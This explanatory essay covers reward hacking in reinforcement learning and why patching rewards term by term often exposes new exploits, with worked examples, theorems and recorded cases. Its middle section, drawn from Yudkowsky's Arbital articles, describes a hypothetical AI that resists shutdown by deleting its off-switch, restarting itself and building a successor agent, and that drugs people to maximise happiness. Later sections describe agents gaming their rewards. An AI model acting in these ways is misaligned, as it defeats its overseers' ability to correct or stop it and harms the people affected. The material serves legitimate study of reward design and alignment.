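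Some designers write a bonus so that the agent can't collect it for doing only part of the task. *PhoneBot* (2026) describes a cheap smartphone-based humanoid that has to learn to stand up from the floor. Its standing bonus multiplies separate scores for height, tilt, pose and stillness. If the designers had added four equal scores instead, a robot lying motionless with its legs in the right pose could have earned about half the points. With multiplication it earns almost nothing. However, a product gives little guidance until all four scores are fairly good. The reward also has separate terms for pose, but they are weak so that the robot gains little by folding its legs while lying down.

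### Old exploits that return

In the worked example, the back-slide returned because the designer changed an unrelated weight. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, recorded a milder case in a simulated legged robot. They started with a reward for moving forward at more than 1 metre per second and a penalty on torque. The robot touched the ground with parts other than its feet, its feet slipped, and it did not trot. They then retrained it nine times, adding a term for each fault and changing the weights. Except for the speed reward, lower numbers are better.

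| Retraining | Weights: contact / slip / gait | Speed reward | Body contact | Foot slip | Gait error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.94 | 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 / none / none | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 100 / none / none | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 10,000 / none / none | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.23 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 10,000 / 1 / none | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.28 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10,000 / 100 / none | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
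| 6 | 10,000 / 10,000 / none | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 10,000 / 1,000 / none | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 10,000 / 1,000 / 100 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 10,000 / 1,000 / 10,000 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

When the engineers raised the contact weight from 1 to 100, the robot's body almost stopped touching the ground, but its feet slipped more than twice as much. A slip weight of 10,000 nearly removed the slipping but cut the speed reward to 0.78, so they went back to 1,000. The gait term then brought back a little of the slipping. Kim and colleagues explain that weights only set the terms' relative importance, and that nobody can predict what a given set will produce.

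These numbers call for some caution because Kim and colleagues wanted to show the advantages of another method, usually changed the weights a hundredfold at a time, and reported only one result per setting, so some of the differences may be chance. The ninth version also had acceptable values for all three faults, though its speed reward was somewhat lower. The faults affected each other, but the patching did eventually produce a trot.

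### What a wider search can find

Suppose the designer of the five-gait robot settles on a bobbing weight of 2, and the robot walks, scoring 1.4. Later, a colleague trains it for longer with more random exploration, and it finds a sixth gait, skidding on its elbows. It skids at a speed of 2.4 and bobs by only 0.1, without inverting its torso or touching its knees to the ground, so this gait scores 2.2.

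Changing the weight on bobbing cannot help, because the skid is faster and smoother than walking. The designer needs to add a penalty of more than 0.8 for elbow contact. The reward function did not change when the skid was discovered, so the exploit already existed and the earlier search had missed it.

The humanoid that glided on its hips was one such surprise. Longer training can also expose a flaw, though it doesn't always. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), corrected rewards for traffic and pandemic simulations kept working under longer training, while results in a glucose-monitoring task eventually got worse.

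### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, argued that designers should expect this pattern when they try to control advanced AI with penalties. His argument appears in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The title refers to the behaviour that is most like the forbidden one but is not covered by the new penalty.

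His main example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it plans to research a new one. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay humans to do it, and then to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, the AI seems helpful again. It later becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

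In Yudkowsky's notation, the AI has a goal U_i in round i, and the best result it can reach is X_i. The programmers dislike X_i and add a penalty P_i:

U_(i+1) = U_i − P_i

The AI then settles on something acceptable. When it gains new options, its best result moves to X_(i+1), which differs from X_i just enough to avoid P_i. Most steps in this story are therefore like the elbow-skid, which appeared when the search widened, rather than the knee-shuffle and the hop, which needed no wider search.

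Yudkowsky says the pattern is foreseeable under three conditions:

1. The AI searches for whatever meets its criterion, so that when one solution is blocked, the search may come upon a similar one that meets the same criterion.
2. The domain is rich, meaning that the possibilities around the blocked solution are too complicated for the designers to be sure they have described them all.
3. The designers have no exact specification of what they value in that domain.

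The second condition fails in tic-tac-toe, because a designer who penalises a program for playing in the centre can check all nine squares and confirm that no other works like the centre. The third fails in chess. Programmers do not have to keep patching a chess program's definition of good play, because the program can identify exactly which final positions are wins, even though people cannot say exactly which moves are good. Yudkowsky adds an exception for a very early, weak chess program. If it kept moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some strange reason, and the programmers forbade that, it might well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

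He also mentions people who obey the letter of the law. When a government bans a profitable practice, businesses often switch to one that is barely legal. He considers law-abiding humans a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but thinks they show that the effect can occur in practice.

Designers do not have to close every loophole, as the essay *Chaining the evil genie* argues. They only have to penalize each one enough that the AI does better with something else. In the worked example, the back-slide remains possible after the first patch, but the robot has better options. However, a penalty can only discourage an exploit that triggers it. The elbow-skid triggers neither the torso penalty nor the knee penalty, so making those larger has no effect on it.

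### Patch-resistant problems

Arbital's *Patch resistance* defines a "patch-resistant" problem as one where the speaker expects most simple fixes to fail and the problem to reappear somewhere else, though it may still be solvable. The article traces most alleged cases to one of two causes.

Some new exploits arise because certain means, such as staying switched on, make almost any goal easier to achieve. A penalty can block one way of staying active without removing the reason to stay active. Suppose programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes the function's code. They subtract a million points for interfering with the function, so the AI writes another function that restarts it after the shutdown. They then penalise running after a shutdown, so the AI builds a second agent to pursue its goals while it is off.

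Other cases arise because the designers have written down a simple goal in place of the complicated one they want. In a hypothetical example, an AI that maximises smiles proposes pinning people's lips into a smile. If the designers redefine the goal as pleasure, it proposes heroin, and if they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes genetic changes that make the body produce opiates. The outcome that maximises a simple goal usually differs from the one that maximises the complicated goal, so correcting one flaw in the simple goal tends to move its maximum to another strange extreme.

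The article compares this with an earlier period of AI research, when programmers represented knowledge as logical rules. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, and an earthquake can set off the alarm, but an alarm during an earthquake does not suggest a burglar. Programmers had to keep adding special cases like this one until causal models made them unnecessary. These models represent how burglars and earthquakes each set off the alarm, and can derive all three conclusions. This suggests that a long run of patches can be a sign that the representation is wrong. For human values, however, the article says there is probably no similarly compact structure. It also says that a system its designers patched until it worked will probably fail badly when it becomes much more capable.

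### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with most of the argument in his comments on the article about unblocked strategies, but he drew a different lesson from it. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise X while ruling out some bad solutions with an improvised penalty Y, because such a design "looks totally doomed". In his view, people who want something they cannot define explicitly have to build a system that does not maximise an explicitly defined quantity. He expected reasonable researchers to work on such designs, or on ones that fail for subtler reasons, rather than repair an obviously unworkable one.

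Yudkowsky answered that he had trouble finding a clear disagreement with Christiano. He suggested that they might differ on whether the advanced systems that matter will maximise anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky thought they would. He expected Christiano to disagree and cite approval agents, which choose actions by how much an overseer would approve of them. Yudkowsky was willing to bet that these designs, once worked out in detail, would also turn out to maximise something. He said he would edit the article to make clear that the problem depends on maximising over a rich domain where nobody can specify the values exactly.

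Christiano was talking about advanced AI that has to act on human values. Designers of walking robots use the form "maximise X except Y", and some of their robots walk well, so the form can work for some tasks. How far the argument applies to robots depends on whether they meet Yudkowsky's conditions.

### Does a simulated robot meet the three conditions?

The first condition holds because training searches for any policy with a high return. The search is usually local, since training changes the policy in small steps, so it will miss many exploits. But if the designer adds a penalty and continues training from the old policy instead of starting over, small steps also make the robot more likely to end up with a close variant of its old gait.

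The domain is also so rich that nobody can check every possible robot gait for one that moves quickly without triggering a penalty. The nine squares of tic-tac-toe can be filled with crosses, noughts and blanks in only 19,683 ways, even counting illegal positions. A robot with 12 joints has more than 244 million poses if each joint can take just five angles, and a gait is a long sequence of poses.

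Whether the third condition holds depends on the task. If the task is to travel as far as possible on flat ground in ten seconds, distance is an exact measure of success, and a robot that slides on its back at 3.0 has done better than one that walks at 2.0. Sliding counts as an exploit only because the designer also wants the robot to walk normally, avoid wearing out its back, or stay upright while holding something. Designers can measure some of these goals directly, but no one has an exact formula for a normal walk.

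An exact test of success may also be useless for training, as with the amulet in NetHack. The designer then trains on a proxy and can face one exploit after another, even though the exact test exists. For patching, the third condition should therefore apply to the reward used in training.

A simulated robot that has to walk normally meets all three conditions, so a patch may well lead to another exploit. The number of patches its designers will need depends on how many behaviours the search can find that still score higher than walking, and the conditions don't determine that. The designers have an advantage over the programmers in Yudkowsky's story, because they can watch every gait in simulation and the robot can't stop them from editing its reward.

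## What does theory say about repairing a reward term by term?

A reward function ranks policies by their expected return. A term added to patch an exploit has to change that ranking, so that the exploit ranks below the intended behaviour. The best-known theorem about added reward terms covers the opposite case, where a designer adds reward to speed up learning and wants the ranking to stay the same.

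### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. At each step, the agent chose one of nine actions, each pairing one of three ways of turning the handlebars with one of three ways of shifting its weight.

In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The bicycle got closer to the goal and earned reward on roughly half of each circle, and it lost nothing on the other half. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their admission that the reward function rewarded this circling.

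Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the right end. An agent loses 1 point per move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right, each move right gains the agent a net 2 points and each move left still loses it 1. The agent can then gain 1 point per lap by going back and forth between two positions.

Whether going back and forth forever from the left-hand end is worth more than going straight to the goal depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth is worth about 51 points and going to the goal about 103. With γ = 0.999, the values are about 501 and 106.

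### Shaping that leaves the ranking unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced bugs like this one to the form of the added reward. Their solution is to give every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and to reward the agent for changes in the score:

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the move and s' is the state after it. For the bicycle, the potential could be the negative of the distance to the goal.

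The difference shows up in a loop between two positions, A and B, where B is closer to the goal. Let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and γ = 0.9. The table leaves out the base reward.

| Added reward | Move from A to B | Move from B to A | One lap, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain progress bonus | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Potential-based | 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 |

The plain bonus gives the agent 3 points on every lap. With the potential-based version, the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. The γ in the formula makes the two amounts equal after discounting, because the move back comes one step later and its reward is multiplied by 0.9.

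The same cancellation happens on any path. If the agent passes through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives

−Φ(s_0) + γΦ(s_1) − γΦ(s_1) + γ²Φ(s_2) − γ²Φ(s_2) + …

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After T steps, all that remains is

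γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks to zero as the episode goes on. The second part depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

This proves the theorem that the same policies are optimal with or without the added term. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to every policy, so nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal.

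Potential-based terms are also the only ones guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every environment. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* add that this uniqueness assumes the environment's dynamics could be anything. In a particular environment, another kind of term may also leave the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies.

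### Terminal states and other conditions

The leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) can distort the reward when an episode ends, because it then has no more time to shrink. Suppose a walking robot's potential is the number of metres it has covered, and the episode ends if it falls. If the discount factor is close to 1, a robot that falls after 5 metres keeps almost 5 points, so the shaping acts as a bonus for falling far from the start.

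The remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The last step then adds 0 − 5 = −5 points, which cancels the earlier progress rewards. The same happens to a robot that reaches its goal, but it still receives the base reward for arriving.

Without discounting (γ = 1), the theorem needs further assumptions. Klassen's version assumes that every policy eventually reaches a final state that the agent can never leave and that gives no further reward. Otherwise an agent could collect rewards forever, and its return might not be finite.

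Knox says in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that designers often ignore these conditions. His slides include a review of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Of the eight papers with reward shaping that his group could examine in full, none used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

Preserving the ranking of policies also does not guarantee that the agent will learn quickly. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of potential-based shaping depends on the base rewards and on the agent's initial Q-values, its starting estimates of each action's return. They propose adding a constant to the potential, which changes how the agent explores but not how the policies rank. Adding c to Φ changes the reward for every step except the last by −(1 − γ)c, so with γ = 0.99, a constant of 100 subtracts 1 point from each of those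 steps. If the Q-values start at zero, they then tend to fall for actions the agent has tried, so it turns to actions it has not tried.

### What the theorem means for patches

Suppose circling in the lagoon is the optimal policy for the boat race when the reward is the game's score. A potential-based term for progress along the course would leave circling optimal, however large the designer made it. A patch that stops the circling must change which policy is optimal, so it cannot be potential-based, and the theorem does not rule out a new exploit.

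Potential-based shaping can still help when the reward function is right but the search is weak. For Irpan's half-cheetah, shaping rewards for intermediate stages of running could help the search find that gait without making any other gait optimal.

A penalty can also repair an exploit caused by bad shaping. The base reward for Klassen's row of positions is fine, since without the bonus the best policy goes straight to the goal. If the designer subtracts 3 points for every move to the left, the bonus and the penalty together form a potential-based term. The agent then loses 2 points per lap, as it did before the designer added anything. The penalty cancels the fault in the bonus, even though it is not potential-based on its own.

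A similar repair might have worked for the boat if OpenAI had written a separate reward for finishing the race. The potential could have been the number of targets the boat had knocked over that were still down. When a target reappeared, the potential would have fallen and the boat would have lost the reward it had gained from that target.

Knox's slides describe another repair, for an agent that moves around a grid. A reward of 1 for each move towards the goal encourages the agent to circle and never arrive. A reward of 0 for moves towards the goal and −1 for all others removes that incentive, but it relies on the designer knowing the right move in every square. Knox asks what happens if somebody moves the goal, or if the designer has misjudged which moves lead to it. The best policy under the reward would then follow the designer's directions to the wrong place.

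### When is it safe to optimise a proxy?

Since most patches change the ranking, a designer would like to know when the new ranking is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer this for a strict definition of safety. They assume that the intended task can be written as a reward function too. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π', such that

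J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π') and J_task(π) > J_task(π')

where J is the expected return. Moving from π to π' would then raise the proxy return and lower the return on the intended task. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to two policies that differ on the intended task.

A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still rank a risky choice incorrectly, as an example from Knox shows. A car can reach its destination, stay parked or crash, and people rank these outcomes in that order. Returns of 10, 0 and −50 match that ranking. But a car that arrives 90 percent of the time and crashes 10 percent of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks driving above staying parked. That is wrong for people who would rather leave the car parked than accept the risk of a crash.

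The general argument starts from how often a policy takes each action in each state. Later visits count for less, just like later rewards. With γ = 0.9, an action taken at step 0 and again at step 2 has a discounted visit count of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. A policy's expected return is then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × (expected discounted visits to s and a under π)

The return is a sum over all pairs of a state s and an action a, and it is linear in the visit counts. A pair visited twice as often contributes twice as much, whatever else the agent does.

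We can therefore draw each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. In a simplified picture with only two coordinates, points with the same proxy return lie on a straight line, as do points with the same return on the intended task. If the two lines through a policy cross at an angle, they divide the area around it into four wedges. In one wedge, the proxy return is higher than at the crossing point and the return on the intended task is lower. If any policy lies in that wedge, the proxy is hackable.

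A stochastic policy chooses its actions with certain probabilities, and small changes to those probabilities can move the point in any direction. So if all stochastic policies are available, some lie in the bad wedge unless the two lines coincide and both returns rise in the same direction. In that case, the proxy and the intended task rank all policies identically.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. In this setting, a proxy can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if it is equivalent to the intended reward, meaning that both rank every policy in the same order, or if at least one of the two is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected return. A constant reward is trivial in a discounted task that never ends. The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case.

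Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds even when we consider only policies whose return is within some small distance of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. Both sets still contain policies whose neighbours in every direction are also in the set.

On its own, a potential-based shaping term shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it is trivial even though the reward varies from step to step. Counting the dimensions in Skalse and colleagues' proof shows that, with discounting, no other terms have this property. An unhackable proxy that is not trivial must therefore be a positive multiple of the intended reward plus potential-based shaping. To make a patched reward unhackable in this way, the patches must correct everything the original proxy got wrong, at the right weights, which amounts to writing out the intended reward in full.

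That is a much higher standard than most designers need. A hackable proxy may never lead to an exploit, because training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts any reversal in the ranking of two policies, however small the difference, including reversals that involve good behaviours with a low proxy return, which training is unlikely to find. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. A designer of a walking robot can accept a reward that ranks hopping and shuffling in the wrong order, as long as walking ranks first.

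### Finite sets of policies

Unhackable proxies are easier to find if the agent can choose from only a finite number of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. It decides for each room whether to clean it, so there are eight deterministic policies. The table lists the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

| Intended reward | Proxy reward | Unhackable over the eight policies? |
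|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | No |

In the second row, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, although the intended reward for the attic is only half as much. In the fourth row, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms together are worth only 2.5. Leaving something out of the proxy does no harm here as long as everything the proxy ignores is worth no more than any difference it counts.

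The proxy in the first row is unhackable only if the robot makes no random choices. A policy that cleans the attic with probability one half and does nothing else has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and an intended return of 1. The proxy ranks the first policy higher and the intended reward ranks it lower, so the proxy is hackable once random policies are allowed. Agents usually explore by choosing some actions at random, so training rarely stays within the eight deterministic policies.

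An unhackable proxy may also be a poor guide. Under the first proxy, cleaning the attic and bedroom already earns the maximum reward of 2, so the robot earns nothing more by also cleaning the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the intended reward, provided at least two of the policies have different visit counts. The proof gradually changes the intended reward into its negative, avoiding trivial rewards on the way, so that every strict ranking has reversed by the end. Because returns change smoothly, two policies must tie just before the first reversal. The reward at that point is the proxy, since it no longer distinguishes those two policies but puts no pair in the wrong order.

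No patch can produce certain rankings of policies. Skalse and colleagues analyse an agent that chooses at every step which of two states, 0 or 1, to be in next. The discount factor is 0.5 and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. The four deterministic policies are to always go to 0, always go to 1, stay put, and always switch. There are 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, but reward functions can produce only 12 of them.

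The visit counts explain why. For any reward function in this environment, the four returns satisfy

J(switch) − J(stay) = 2[J(go to 0) − J(stay)] + 2[J(go to 1) − J(stay)]

If the designer ranks both "go to 0" and "go to 1" above staying put, the right-hand side is positive, so switching must also rank above staying put. A designer who wants switching to come last cannot get that ranking by adding reward terms for states and actions. The agent would need a different description of its situation, such as one that includes its previous state.

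### What happens to whatever the reward leaves out

Many exploits, such as the knee-shuffle, come from an omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of this situation. It describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about, such as speed, smoothness and low wear. Its main assumptions are:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute.
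- The attributes compete for limited resources. Raising any of them uses some up, and lowering any of them frees some.
- The robot's proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of these.
- The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can get. The person knows nothing else about how it will behave.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the robot could slightly lower one that was above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. That would increase the proxy further, so the world would not yet have settled.

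Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. None of the four attributes can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, so that utility, which is their sum, is 16. As the system moves resources to revenue and engagement, utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The starting values are invented, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's graphs have a similar shape, with an early gain followed by a loss, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

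A designer who checked this system early would conclude that the proxy was working well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss has no limit under two conditions. At least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must eventually make it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each attribute brings less benefit relative to the resources it uses as its amount grows. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, and a better optimisation algorithm would not prevent this.

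In this model, a patch for a missing attribute raises J by one. If J is still less than L, the theorem still applies to the patched proxy. A proxy with 16 of 17 attributes can eventually do as much damage as one with a single attribute, although it may take longer. But the theorem describes optimisation carried to its limit. Real training often stops much earlier, and a missing attribute such as joint wear may have a minimum that the designer can accept.

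### Changing the proxy while the robot works

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. Of the models discussed here, this one is the closest to patching.

The first result is that, without further assumptions, the best gain the person can guarantee is zero, by switching the robot off immediately. This is because, before the first check, the robot might destroy a great deal of an attribute the proxy omits in exchange for a tiny gain in the proxy.

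Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, which means that it does not waste resources. It may lower a missing attribute only to raise one in the proxy. They also assume that utility and the resource limits are smooth and that extra amounts bring no increasing benefits. The person can then choose attributes by their sensitivity:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

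An attribute's sensitivity is how much utility the person gains from one more unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, any small efficient improvement in the proxy also improves utility. After each small improvement, the person recalculates the sensitivities and chooses the attributes again.

In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so the attributes with the smallest values matter most. At the start, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.5, and the other two attributes each have about 0.07. The designer's proxy is therefore the right one at first. It is no longer right once all four attributes reach 5, and the person should stop the system there.

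This procedure can also stop too soon. Suppose the attributes are at 3, 3, 3 and about 8.5, and the proxy may include only two. Three attributes are now equally sensitive, so the person has no clear top two and the guarantee no longer holds. Utility is about 17.5, below the possible 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by assuming that the robot can hold every attribute missing from the proxy constant. The person then repeatedly gives it a proxy containing the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the process converges to the best possible state. In the example, the robot would move resources from the attribute at 8.5 to one of those at 3. They acknowledge that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

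The guarantees for repeated updating depend on three conditions that patching often fails to meet. The person must know how much each attribute matters in the current state, including attributes the proxy leaves out. The robot must change the world only a little between checks. It must also not interfere with the person's ability to update the proxy.

Patching also differs from the model. A designer usually trains until the policy stops improving, looks at the result and adds a term to the existing ones. In the model, the person steps in after a small change, and the new proxy may drop attributes that the old one contained. So the theorem supports frequent correction during optimisation, but it does not show that a growing list of penalties will converge if the designer adds each one after a full round of training.

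### When patching must end

For most tasks, some reward function makes the intended policy optimal. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a reward can make any desired behaviour optimal, and they give a version for ordinary reward functions. If the intended policy is deterministic, a simple reward gives 0 for the action it would take in each state and −1 for every other action. Writing this reward requires knowing the intended action in every state, and a designer who knew that would not need to train a policy. Designers who patch a reward are trying to reach a suitable one with less knowledge.

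A counting argument shows when the attempt must succeed. Suppose that m policies have a return at least as high as the intended policy under the original reward, and that five conditions hold:

1. The number m is finite.
2. Training always finds the policy with the highest return, and the designer recognises it if it is an exploit.
3. Each patch lowers the return of that exploit below the return of the intended policy.
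4. No patch lowers the return of the intended policy.
5. Nothing that the designer does later raises an exploit back above the intended policy.

Every patch then removes at least one policy from the m that scored above the intended policy, and adds none. After at most m patches, the intended policy ranks first. In the five-gait example, three gaits scored above walking, so three patches of this kind would have been enough.

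A finite set of policies can still be too large to penalize one by one. An agent on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves in each has 4^100 deterministic policies, about 10^60. Patching is practical only because a single penalty, such as one for knee contact, can lower the return of a huge number of policies at once.

With continuous movements, m is usually infinite and the sequence may never end. If the designer extends the torso penalty just far enough to cover a robot sliding on its side at 89 degrees, the robot could move to 88.5 degrees, then 88.25, and so on, halving the change each time. The designer could add penalties forever without getting the robot below 88 degrees. If every patch also covered the next 5 degrees, 18 patches would be enough for the whole range from 90 degrees to 0. But for a robot with 12 joints that each move through 90 degrees, the designer could need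 18^12 patches, more than a quadrillion, in the worst case if each patch covered a 5-degree range in every joint.

The fourth condition fails when the intended behaviour also triggers the penalty, as walking did with the penalty on bobbing. A penalty leaves the intended policy's return unchanged only if it applies to states and actions that the policy never visits. An agent that explores at random has some chance of taking almost any action, so even a good walk will occasionally bring a knee to the ground. The argument then no longer guarantees success, because policies that used to rank below the intended one may now rank above it.

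Designers break the fifth condition when they reduce an old penalty weight or add a bonus that an old exploit can collect. Kim and colleagues had good reason to lower their penalty for slipping feet, but after such a change, designers can no longer tell from a list of past patches which exploits are still unprofitable. The guarantee would hold if designers only added penalties and never reduced them, but then they could not correct any weight that was too high.

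The second condition is the hardest to check, because a weak search can miss an exploit that earns more reward, as it missed the elbow-skid. Patching then stops, but not for the reason given in the counting argument, and the count resumes if a stronger search finds the missed exploit.

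## Do patches hold in the recorded cases?

Many published accounts describe an exploit, and some add how the designers stopped it, but only a few describe what the agent did afterwards. The best-documented cases come from games and simulated robots. In several of them, the designers changed the environment as well as the reward function, or didn't change the reward function at all.

### Watching flowers and flipping bricks

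Whidden fixed the Pokémon Red agent that watched flowers by changing only a number in the reward function. After he raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

The repair presumably worked because waves and flowers change only part of the screen, while a new place changes most of it. Dharna and colleagues doubt that such problems will always be this easy to fix. They write that an agent given a description of the scene instead of raw pixels would have gained nothing from the flowers' exact shapes and colours. But it might have found some other way to keep its descriptions changing.

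The Lego task in which a robot arm flipped a brick instead of stacking it took more work. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated arm 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing with a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, so they also rewarded the intermediate stages.

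| Stage | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125, rising as they get closer |
| Fingers at the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaching the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5, rising as it gets closer |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

While Popov and colleagues were designing these terms, the arm sometimes gripped the brick in a way unsuitable for stacking. Sometimes it never stacked the brick, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. It flipped the brick because the grasping reward measured height from the wrong point on it. Popov and colleagues do not describe how they corrected this, but the obvious repair is to measure from a different point.

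Under the weights in the table, an arm that holds the brick for a whole episode can earn at most 75 points, even right next to the second brick. Arms that stacked reliably earned more than 100. Holding on to the brick was therefore a local optimum, like the half-cheetah moving on its back. With rewards only for reaching, grasping and stacking, the arm never got beyond grasping. When Popov and colleagues added the terms that rise with closeness, it learned the whole task. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

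They also avoided the extra terms by changing where episodes began. A controller that could already do the task moved the arm part of the way, and the learning agent took over from there. Every agent trained this way learned to stack within a million steps, using only a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and nothing for a flipped brick. But the method needs a person or a trained controller that can already stack bricks.

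### Two exploits in StarCraft

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark, each agent controls one unit in a small army that fights an army run by the game's built-in AI. The designers rewarded agents for reducing the enemy's health and shield points. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists further rewards of 10 points for each enemy killed and 200 for winning.

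Enemy units of the Protoss race have shields that regenerate once a unit has been out of combat for a set time, according to *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recover, and then damage them again.

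Suppose an army faces five enemies, each with 100 health points and 50 shield points (these figures are invented). If it kills them without letting any shield recover, it earns 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning, or 1,000 in total. Each full shield recharge lets the army earn another 50. Ignoring discounting, 20 recharges would double the return, and the army could still collect the rewards for killing and winning at the end. A larger reward for winning would discourage this only if the delay made victory less likely.

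Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers patched this exploit, but they don't say how. The patch may not have removed the reward for recharged shields. *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a simpler version of the benchmark, describes the original as still rewarding agents for all the health and shield points they remove. The benchmark scales its rewards so that the return should be between 0 and 20, but it can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate.

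The other exploit involved the edge of the battlefield. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, recalls that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going well. When they watched the agents, they saw that units had run out of the area where the agents controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently.

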